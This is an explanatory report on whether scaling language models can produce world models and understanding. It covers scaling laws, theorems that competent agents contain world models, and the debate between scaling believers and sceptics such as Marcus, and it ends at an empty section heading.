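# Can scaling neural networks alone produce understanding of the world?

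## What scaling, world models and understanding mean

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by using more adjustable numbers inside the network, more text to learn from and more computation. Some researchers expect that a network that predicts text well enough must eventually come to represent the world the text describes. Others expect it to keep misrepresenting the world however large it grows. Much of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "scaling", "world model" and "understanding" in several senses.

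### Learning from text

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A network's size is the number of parameters it has; OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, starts from random parameters, so the network's early guesses are worthless. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe the loop that improves them, known as next-token prediction, with the example "the cat jumped on the". Given those words, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the original text continues with "table" and the network gave that token a low probability, it incurs a large penalty. An algorithm then works out which small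 change to each parameter would have made "table" more probable, and makes that change. The loop repeats over a very large body of writing. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next.

If the network gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty is −ln p, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty over all tokens is called the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and is measured in nats. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.69 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4, meaning that the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the loss also measures compression,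 because a program can store likely tokens in very few bits and use more only for surprising ones, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. To check that a network has not simply memorised its training text, researchers measure the loss on text they kept out of training.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 a group led from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found that this loss falls along a remarkably regular curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on about 20 million web pages, which they had gathered by following links that Reddit users had rated well. Where data was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

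L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant, about 88 trillion, whose value depends on how text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how fast the loss falls as the network grows. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16 percent. A model with a loss of 3.0 nats would go to about 2.5. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only 5 percent, and halving the loss would take about nine thousand times as many parameters. The returns diminish steeply, but they are predictable. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar law for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. The shape of the network mattered very little by comparison. A network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48.

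Taken literally, the formula sends the loss to zero as N grows, which cannot be right. Text is not fully predictable, even for a reader who knows everything about its subject, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends must level off for this reason. A later formula, from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, has the levelling-off built in. They trained over 400 models at Google's DeepMind laboratory and fitted

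L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible term, an estimate of the loss that a perfect predictor would still incur because writers are free to go on in more than one way. The middle term is the price of having a finite network, and the last is the price of finite training data.

For a fixed amount of computation, reducing the loss due to limited parameters increases the loss due to limited text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same computation on Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size trained on more than four times the text. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range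 of tests. Hoffmann's team advised increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, whereas the 2020 work had favoured parameters.

How far such curves can be extended is uncertain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem, since slopes vary with experimental conditions. A more basic limit is that a scaling law predicts loss on text and does not measure truth. Suppose that three in ten texts containing the words "the Great Wall of China is visible from" continue with "the Moon". The prediction with the lowest loss then gives "the Moon" a probability of three in ten, regardless of what astronauts report. Accurate information about the world often helps prediction because, for example, dropped glasses fall in most texts that mention them. But the help is indirect, and the two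 camps dispute how much of this information a network needs to reach a given loss.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The philosophers of science Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims that are both called the "scaling hypothesis". Their weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on unseen text keeps falling as a power law of the computation used in training. Their strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls.

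The weak claim is easy to test, because it would be false if developers used far more computation and the loss stopped falling. That had not happened by late 2026. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of the company's models going back to 2022, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had dropped by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This rules out a plateau, at least on the test material, which came from OpenAI's own code. It is weaker evidence for the power law, because the losses are given by release date, not by parameter count or computation, and better training methods could account for part of the drop. No one knows how much further the loss can fall, and Pachocki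 counts this unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, since people care about loss only because they believe ability comes with it. The strong hypothesis is the one that matters, but they argue that nobody could refute it in its usual form. Its defenders describe emergent abilities as sudden and unpredictable, so they do not commit to which abilities will appear or at what model size. If an expected ability fails to appear, they can always wait for a larger model.

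Some of the suddenness may also come from how answers are scored. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2023 study by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, in which apparent jumps in arithmetic disappeared once the researchers gave partial credit. When only fully correct answers count, steady improvement on individual digits can look like a sudden jump. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.5 gets a whole five-digit answer right about 3 percent of the time, while one that gets each digit right with probability 0.9 does so about 59 percent of the time.

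The charge of unfalsifiability seems right for the version it targets, but it depends on the word "unpredictable". A prediction that models beyond a certain size will stop accepting absurd premises could turn out to be false. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether lower loss brings improvement on the language tasks people care about. Chinchilla provided one piece of evidence that it does, on the tests of its time. That evidence doesn't establish that lower loss also brings a correct picture of the world. Believers in scaling usually argue for this connection using what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis, which holds that to predict text it has never seen, a network has to condense its training data into something like a simulation of the process that produced them.

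### World models

The idea of such an inner simulation is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality, on which it could try out actions and pick the best before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces what followed. In the late 1960s a program called SHRDLU could answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block, using a model of a tabletop that its programmer had written by hand. Such models could not be extended to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they could build an approximation of their surroundings from experience, without a programmer writing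 it.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causes and yield predictions. This definition excludes a complete record of past events, which is not compressed, and a list of words that tend to occur together, which is compressed but captures no causes. This report uses "world model" to mean an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which a system can use to work out consequences.

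That still covers very different things, which Mitchell sorts by the questions they can be used to answer, following a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT. At the bottom is a look-up table, a fixed list of questions with stored answers. A map of the solar system also shows which of two planets is closer to the Sun, even for pairs nobody thought to list. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. When one researcher reports a world model inside a network and another denies it, they may well agree about the network but have different levels of this scale in mind.

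People in engineering and commerce now also use the term "world model". In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model is a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. With the rise of video generation, people also apply the term to whole systems that produce moving scenes. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and programs that predict observations and actions together, and calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

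These uses concern a system's purpose or output, whereas the dispute over language models is about what the system represents internally. A video generator may produce a convincing video of a falling object without any consistent internal record of where the object is, while a model that only writes text may have such a record. Zhu allows for this possibility because text is full of descriptions of actions and their results, so training on next-token prediction may teach a network something about how the world changes even though nobody designed it to.

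### Three senses of understanding

"Understanding" is harder to define, and people who argue about it tend to mean one of three things. The first is that a system gives the right answers. The second is that it reaches its answers using an internal world model that matches the subject. The third is that its words are connected to the things they are about, through perception, action or some other link, which philosophers and AI researchers call grounding.

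A network can perform well without having learned the relevant structure, and people may not notice at first. Mitchell recalls a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on pictures like those in its training set. Then the researchers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photographs.

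Suppose a glass falls off a kitchen table. A language model that continues "the glass hit the tiles and" with "shattered" has performed well, but it may have done so only because writers often put those words together. Enough such phrases in its training data would also let it handle plastic cups and thick carpets correctly, as long as somebody had written about them.

Suppose instead that the network has internal quantities that track the height of the table, the hardness of the floor and the brittleness of the glass, and that it combines them according to the laws of physics. It should give sensible answers about cases that no text describes. For example, a fall from a table twice as high takes about 1.4 times as long, because the time grows with the square root of the height. But a network that represents the fall correctly can still give a wrong answer. If the preceding text reads like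 a cartoon, it might write that the glass bounced.

Grounding, meaning a system's connection to the things it represents, is also distinct from modelling those things accurately. An ordinary physics program can correctly compute the fall of an object labelled "glass", but its programmer could change the label to "vase" without changing any of the numbers. The people who use the program connect it to real glasses. A one-year-old who has drunk from glasses and dropped one has had plenty of contact with them, but would do badly at predicting whether the next one will break. Philosophers dispute whether understanding requires such contact, and whether text written by people who have it could pass it on.

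The distinction matters because people often cite evidence for one sense of understanding in arguments about another. An exam score is direct evidence of performance. It is evidence of structure only if shortcuts like the ruler can be ruled out, and it is hardly evidence of grounding.

### What "alone" covers

Whether scaling alone can produce any of this depends on what counts as scaling. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) defines a scaling law as a relation between parameters, tokens and expected loss for a single family of models, typically with the same architecture and training data. This corresponds to narrow scaling, which means adding parameters and text while keeping the same kind of network and the same next-token objective.

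Broad scaling means using more computation for any general learning method, including reinforcement learning and training on images, video or action. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods of search and learning, given enough computation, overtake programs that rely on human expertise. His examples included chess and Go programs, which did not use next-token prediction. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also relied on broad scaling in 2025, when Quanta Magazine reported that they were counting on video and 3D simulations, alongside text, to produce a world model.

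Today's leading models already go beyond narrow scaling. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows it. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This result is compatible with scepticism about narrow scaling, and believers in broad scaling can count it as a success.

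A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, symbols or a formal checker, and people supply the rules. If such a system models the world correctly where a network alone does not, scale may have contributed to the result but did not produce it alone. The distinction is not always clear, because a network can learn through reinforcement learning to write and run a program, and the two sides of the debate sometimes disagree about which of them such a system supports.

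## The case that larger models will come to understand

Believers in scaling rarely write their case out as an argument. Put together from the people who have made it best known, it goes roughly like this:

1. As networks get more parameters, text and computation, they keep getting better at next-token prediction.
2. Beyond some level of accuracy, a network can predict text only by modelling the people and events that gave rise to it.
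3. Training can find such a model without anyone designing its concepts or rules.
4. The absurd mistakes of existing models come from a world model that is still rough, and not from the lack of some part that more training could never supply.

If all four premises hold, a large enough network will model the world about as well as people do, or better. The argument is about the network's internal structure and does not address grounding.

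Measured loss was still falling in late 2026, which gives the claim about prediction some support. But nobody knows how far loss must fall before a network has to form a world model. Text is also finite. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, accepted in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would run out one day, and that developers would then need other ways to improve their models. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between an invented believer and an invented skeptic. The skeptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist.

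That estimate assumed that ability has to come from pretraining. Developers have since found another source in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when an automatic check finds its answer correct. This method accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, according to Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. That progress supports the expectation that models will improve, but it does little to support an argument that rests on predicting text.

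### Prediction and what lies behind the text

Sutskever defended the link between prediction and understanding with an example he gave the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). In his example, a network has read a mystery novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. The network must predict the name, but any suspect's name would fit grammatically. A reader who has followed the clues closely can often narrow the choice to two or three people. If the network can do so too, Sutskever argued, it must have understood something significant about the novel.

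Sutskever gave Patel a more general version, close to the compression hypothesis, in which a good predictor has to work out what in the world produces the statistics of human writing. People write as they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor has to represent these as well. He even thought such a network could extrapolate from ordinary people to what someone with far greater insight would write. Patel's believer adds that predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires understanding the gene-centred view of evolution. The believer also says that training on computer code makes a network better at reasoning in ordinary language, as if it had extracted a logic common to both.

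The detective story is persuasive because it depends on predicting one particular word, but training lowers the average loss over all words. With eight suspects, a network that has no idea who did it gives each name a probability of one eighth and has a loss of 2.08 nats on that word. A network that has narrowed the field to two has a loss of 0.69. That is a big improvement for one token, but it lowers the average loss over a 100,000-token novel by only 0.000014. The 2022 scaling formula gives a gap between Gopher and Chinchilla that is several thousand times as large. The calculation understates the benefit of following the plot, which also helps predict other words, such as what a guilty character says under questioning. Still, a network can reach a low average loss without being able to work out who the murderer is.

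Sutskever can reply that he was talking about a network that predicts *really* well. Once a network has learned the easy regularities of spelling, grammar and style, it can reduce its loss further only by learning the hard ones. This seems right, so the argument is strong for an ideal predictor but much weaker for any particular model. A real network may also guess the culprit from the conventions of the genre, or from reviews of the novel in its training data.

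A network trained to predict text learns what writers are likely to say, which may not be true. The culprit in a novel is whoever the author chose, and people writing about the real world can be wrong, as when they claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A perfect predictor may well distinguish truth from error internally, because knowing the truth helps to predict what well-informed people will write, but low loss doesn't require its output to be true.

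Patel's skeptic objects to treating compression as intelligence. On this view, Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and someone who has the theory isn't more intelligent for having it. The skeptic argues that the training algorithm did the compressing, so it deserves the credit rather than the resulting network. That is a fair point about the ability to form *new* models. But the skeptic still grants that the network may contain a good model of what it was trained on, which is most of what the argument from prediction was meant to show.

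Sutskever himself warned Greenberg that understanding is nebulous, whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts. This explains why developers work on prediction, but it doesn't show that understanding comes with it.

### Proofs that competent agents contain a model

For systems that act, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the intuition with proofs in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, where each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", and a goal's depth is the number of steps in the sequence. A goal can also allow either of two sequences. The agent counts as competent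 if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

They prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a transition has P = 0.7 and an agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible one. The error in the agent's model of P is at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.007 at depth 10,001. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one usually fails, but at depth 10,001 its model must still give P to within about 0.02.

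The proof recovers the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Say that a robot's "forward" action gets it through a narrow doorway with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to estimate that probability. The observer sets this goal: *either* turn left, then try the doorway ten times and get through at most r times, *or* turn right, then try it ten times and get through more than r times. The robot's first turn shows which alternative it considers more likely to succeed. With r = 6, a competent robot turns right, because it has a 65 percent chance of getting through more than six times. With r = 7, it turns left, because it has a 62 percent chance of getting through at most seven times. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability lies between about 0.64 and 0.74. With a hundred tries instead of ten, the range shrinks to about one percentage point. An imperfect robot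 may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less accurate, so the formula includes δ. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to recover a model of the whole environment.

Richens and colleagues also tried this on a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still had a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to manage longer goals.

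The theorem assumes that agents always act the same way in the same situation and observe the full state, but chatbots usually pick their words partly at random and see only what is in the conversation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For randomised agents, the proof requires the agent to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, and the world model that can be recovered is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that competence on a much smaller family of goals is enough.

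*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem about causes. The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, whose value depends on conditions that the decision does not change. The conditions are then altered, for instance by fixing one variable or shifting another, and the agent learns what has changed but cannot practise. The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the conditions, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. If the agent decides nearly optimally after every such change, or any mixture of them, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, meaning which variables influence which and how strongly. This holds except in finely tuned environments, and the approximation becomes exact as the decisions become optimal.

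Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. A simplified version shows how an observer can work out from the doctor's decisions whether the treatment affects the disease. Compared with doing nothing, the doctor gains one point for flagging a patient who has the disease as high-risk and loses one for flagging a patient who doesn't. If a treated patient has the disease with probability p, flagging treated patients is worth 2p − 1 points on average, or −0.6 if p is 0.2. Now mix them with other patients who all have the disease, without marking who is who. If treated patients make up a share q of the ward, flagging is worth q(2p − 1) + (1 − q) points on average, which is zero at q = 1 / (2(1 − p)), or 0.625. A good doctor flags everybody when the treated share is below 62.5 percent and nobody when it is above. An observer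 who finds this switching point can calculate p. The same procedure with untreated patients gives the probability of disease without the treatment, and if the two probabilities differ, the treatment affects the disease.

These results rule out one sceptical position, that a system could be broadly and reliably competent at long tasks in a world like this while containing no information about how that world works. They show that a competent system must have a model of the world, but not that a larger network will become competent. Richens and Everitt state explicitly that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't show that training is sufficient to learn one, and that learning one is impossible if the training data do not determine the model. For instance, a table of how often two things occur together generally leaves open which causes the other, however large the network trained on it.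 Text is a richer source because people also write about experiments and causes, but the theorems don't settle whether it is rich enough.

Sceptics can even use these results. If competence requires an accurate model, training a general agent is at least as hard as learning how the world works, as Richens and colleagues themselves conclude. A competent agent may also model rare events poorly. For a transition with probability 0.001, the estimate of an agent with 90 percent of the best success rate at depth 101 may be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the true value, so the agent may not distinguish a rare event from an impossible one. Many of the questions that language models get wrong are about unusual situations of this kind.

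A second theorem in the 2025 paper shows that an agent that only has to bring about the right *next* state can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Pretraining alone doesn't make a network pursue goals that take many steps, so the main theorem is more relevant to models that developers have trained further for long tasks. That theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Finding out what a network uses requires looking inside it, as researchers have done with networks trained on the board game Othello.

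### The record of general methods

Believers mostly appeal to history to argue that training will produce competence. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes how the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to write down what human players know. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning by self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and cylinders, and neural networks later made these methods obsolete.

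Sutton sees one pattern in all four. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and others make the breakthrough by using more computation for search and learning. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so over a period somewhat longer than a typical research project, the methods that can use more of it pull ahead. Sutton adds that the contents of minds are too complex for anybody to write down, so designers should leave the system to discover such things as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. Critics of language models want to build in much the same things. If Sutton is right, that approach will fail even where the critics are right about what is wrong with the models.

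Four cases chosen by one researcher are suggestive, but they can't establish a law. Chess and Go also have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program could generate as much experience as its computer allowed, and the result of each game showed whether it had played well. Most statements about the world can't be tested this way. The winning systems also kept some human design. Sutton mentions convolution, which wires a network to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need sophisticated algorithms, provided they improve with computation.

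The lesson therefore supports scaling in general. But Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that he does not think language models are the right way to apply it, because they learn from human writing and not from experience.

### Shrinking errors and a five-year-old

In 2022, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave the best-known defence of the claim that mistakes show a rough model of the world rather than the lack of one. He was replying to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had published lists of absurd answers from OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Marcus granted that GPT-3 did better than GPT-2, but thought it had only seen more word sequences and still lacked any model of the world. He offered to bet that he and a colleague would find plenty of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty.

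Alexander disputed the inference. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, and he put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. By that estimate, a network a hundred thousand times smaller than a brain could reason a little, and one a thousand times smaller could reason noticeably better. Alexander found it strange to conclude from this that no such network would ever reason well. If GPT-2 could solve 20 percent of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 40 percent, he argued, then anyone who predicts a ceiling ought to name a type of problem that no successor will solve, and Marcus had not done so.

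This argument is a convincing reply to the claim that the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3 have refuted scaling. It doesn't show that there is no ceiling, since scores of 20 and 40 percent are as compatible with a curve that levels off at 80 as with one that reaches 100. Alexander didn't claim that it did, and put himself "close to 50-50" on whether scale could produce world-modelling.

Marcus treated world-modelling as a distinct ability that a system either has or lacks. Alexander's second argument was that people have world models only in the sense that they have consistent preferences. Their thinking is a mess of patterns that comes close to the ideal when it works well. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent to GPT-3's 63, though nobody supposes that a five-year-old lacks a part of the brain that adults have. He also pointed out that people accept absurd events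 in dreams, and he cited the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow and then asked what colour the bears were in snowy Novaya Zemlya. One man answered that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander concludes that people build logical reasoning, with effort and the right culture, out of a more basic ability to predict patterns.

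He thinks the brain's anatomy fits this. When one region dies, another can often take over its work. The brain has a fairly consistent area for reading, although writing is too recent for such an area to have evolved. Humans and chimpanzees separated about five million years ago, which was long enough for the human brain to grow larger but probably not for a new design to evolve.

The comparison with the child is a weak measurement. It involves one child, and on a list of, say, 15 questions, a gap of ten percentage points is one or two answers. Marcus picked the questions to expose GPT's failings, so they are not a fair sample of what either the child or the network could do, and if anything they make GPT-3 look worse than it was. More importantly, similar scores can have different causes. A child may fail a question because she doesn't know a word or has never seen a courtroom. To learn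 whether GPT-3 failed for similar reasons, one would have to compare which questions each got wrong, and how. The child also finds her way around a house and picks up cups every day, while GPT-3 had no such record.

If even one child has a world model and still gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong, then wrong answers to such questions don't prove that a system has no world model. That defeats Marcus's proof, but it gives no positive reason to think that GPT-3 had a world model. Luria's interviews are less help, because a man who refuses to talk about what he hasn't seen may be unwilling, rather than unable, to reason from a stranger's premise.

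Alexander ended with five forecasts. Three of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's.

- 97 percent: before 2030 there will be a language model based on deep learning that Marcus himself admits is significantly better than those of 2022.
- 66 percent: before 2030 there will be one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and for example beats a ten-year-old on this kind of question.
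- 90 percent: the first system that most people agree is AGI will descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning that produced GPT-3.
- 66 percent: the same, and it will not involve a paradigm shift in which people deliberately add neurosymbolic systems of the kind Marcus favours.
- 40 percent: the same, and it will involve no paradigm shift at all beyond the bare minimum, such as sensors, actuators and room for longer inputs.

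The 66 and 40 percent forecasts about AGI each add a condition to the forecast before, so the drop at each step is the probability Alexander gave to the outcomes that the new condition excludes. He gave 24 percent to AGI that combines deep learning with a neurosymbolic addition and 26 percent to AGI that needs some other new idea. Although he is a prominent defender of scaling, he thought scale with minor additions would more likely than not fall short.

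### Believers in 2026

Later believers have hedged in a similar way. In 2023 Patel put the chance of reaching AGI by 2040 through scaling *together with* better algorithms and hardware at 70 percent, and the chance that the skeptic is right at 30 percent. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a podcast interview quoted by Transformer that scaling up today's methods, with some innovation, might be enough to reach AGI. He put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 percent. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and reports that most leading researchers expect more data and computation to keep making models more powerful in the near future. Someone who doubts that the models have an accurate picture of the world could share that expectation, because it is only about performance.

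Sutskever, who had given the argument from prediction its best-known form, had changed his emphasis by November 2025. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026 on, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In the interview itself, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This remark is about the results of training in practice, so it is consistent with his older claim that perfect prediction would require understanding. The change was not a complete reversal, since he had already told Patel in 2023 that next-token prediction would go very far but was probably not the final form of AGI, and that if AI disappointed people, the reason would be a lack of reliability.

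## The case that more data cannot supply a model of the world

Gary Marcus and his frequent co-author Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, also complain mainly about unreliability, but they do not expect larger models to fix it. They think language models make many strange mistakes because the models keep no explicit record of objects, people, times and causes that they could update as a story or conversation goes on. More text improves a network's guesses about which words follow which, but it does not create such a record. Larger networks should therefore make fewer mistakes on familiar material but remain unreliable elsewhere.

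### One cause behind many mistakes

The evidence for a common cause began with lists of failures. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) reported non sequiturs and mistakes in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning and in keeping track of objects and people. Two years later, Scott Alexander showed that a newer GPT-3 passed four of six prompts the original had failed. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that some examples had improved but none of the general problems had gone away. Davis added that Alexander had retested only questions the old version got wrong, so he could not have seen whether the newer version failed any that the old one had passed. Because answers vary from run to run, a model that gets every question right half the time will also pass about half of its earlier failures on a second try without having improved. Davis found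 a much smaller gain on the full set of questions he and Marcus had used.

Repeated failures in the same categories are weaker evidence than they seem, because the categories cover most of what people reason about, so almost any mistake would fit into one of them.

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. Google DeepMind's researchers use the term for a function that predicts the next state, which would probably not be enough for him. Ordinary chess programs have a world model in his sense because they keep a list of which piece stands on which square and update it after every move. ChatGPT correctly told Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it tried to make that move in a game with one of his readers. The computer scientist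 Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus thinks this happens because a network can imitate recorded games in the opening, where the same moves recur, but not in the middle of a game, where billions of positions are possible.

A network that tracked the board imperfectly would also play worse as the game went on. If it misplaced a piece once in a hundred moves, it would have the wrong position in a third of games by move 40. Failures as early as Acher's are harder to explain by accumulated errors. Such failures may also persist in current models. A July 2026 blog post, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, describes illegal moves by these models on a test called ChessBench, though a chatbot wrote the summary in the post.

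Marcus also observes that nobody can find the place in a language model where it stores everything about a given person. This shows that the network has no record a programmer could read, but it could still have one in another form, and Marcus allows one solid exception, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello.

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from experience. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites, with no built-in notion of nouns, objects, space or time. It wrote fluently but scored only about 20.6 percent on Marcus's pilot test. Marcus also disputed Sutskever's argument that a perfect predictor of text must understand it, objecting that people constantly understand sentences they could not have predicted.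 For example, Shakespeare's audience may not have expected him to compare anyone to a summer's day, but they knew what he meant.

This shows that understanding doesn't require prediction. Sutskever had claimed that prediction requires understanding, which the example doesn't address. Marcus's better argument is that GPT-2 could often predict that a number came next but not which number. A perfect predictor would need to do both, so the remaining dispute is whether training on text ever produces one.

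### Tracking a wallet through a story

What such a record would contain is easiest to see in an example from *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of Marcus and Davis's 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. In a scene from the children's book *Farmer Boy*, nine-year-old Almanzo has found a wallet in the street. He asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. Almanzo shows him the wallet, and Mr. Thompson snatches it and counts the money twice. To follow this, a reader has to keep track of where the wallet is and, separately, of what Mr. Thompson believes about it:

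| Moment | Where the wallet is | What Mr. Thompson believes |
|---|---|---|
| Before Almanzo speaks | With Almanzo | It is in his pocket |
| Almanzo asks his question | With Almanzo | It may be lost |
| Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket | With Almanzo | It is lost |
| Almanzo shows the wallet | With Almanzo | Almanzo has it |
| Mr. Thompson counts the money | With Mr. Thompson | He has it back, with nothing missing |

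Most of the last column is not in the text, so readers fill it in from general knowledge: people drop things without noticing, they usually keep wallets in their pockets, and they can feel through the cloth whether a pocket is empty. With the table filled in, a reader can easily say why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket, or whether he knew of his loss before Almanzo spoke. Readers can apply the same knowledge when the story changes. If a robber had taken the wallet at knifepoint, Mr. Thompson would have known about it all along. If Almanzo had found his own grandmother's wallet, Mr. Thompson would have had no reason to get excited.

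In November 2018, Marcus and Davis asked a leading model on the Allen Institute for AI's website four simple questions about the scene. It got two right, and it said Mr. Thompson had *found* the wallet.

### What symbols would add

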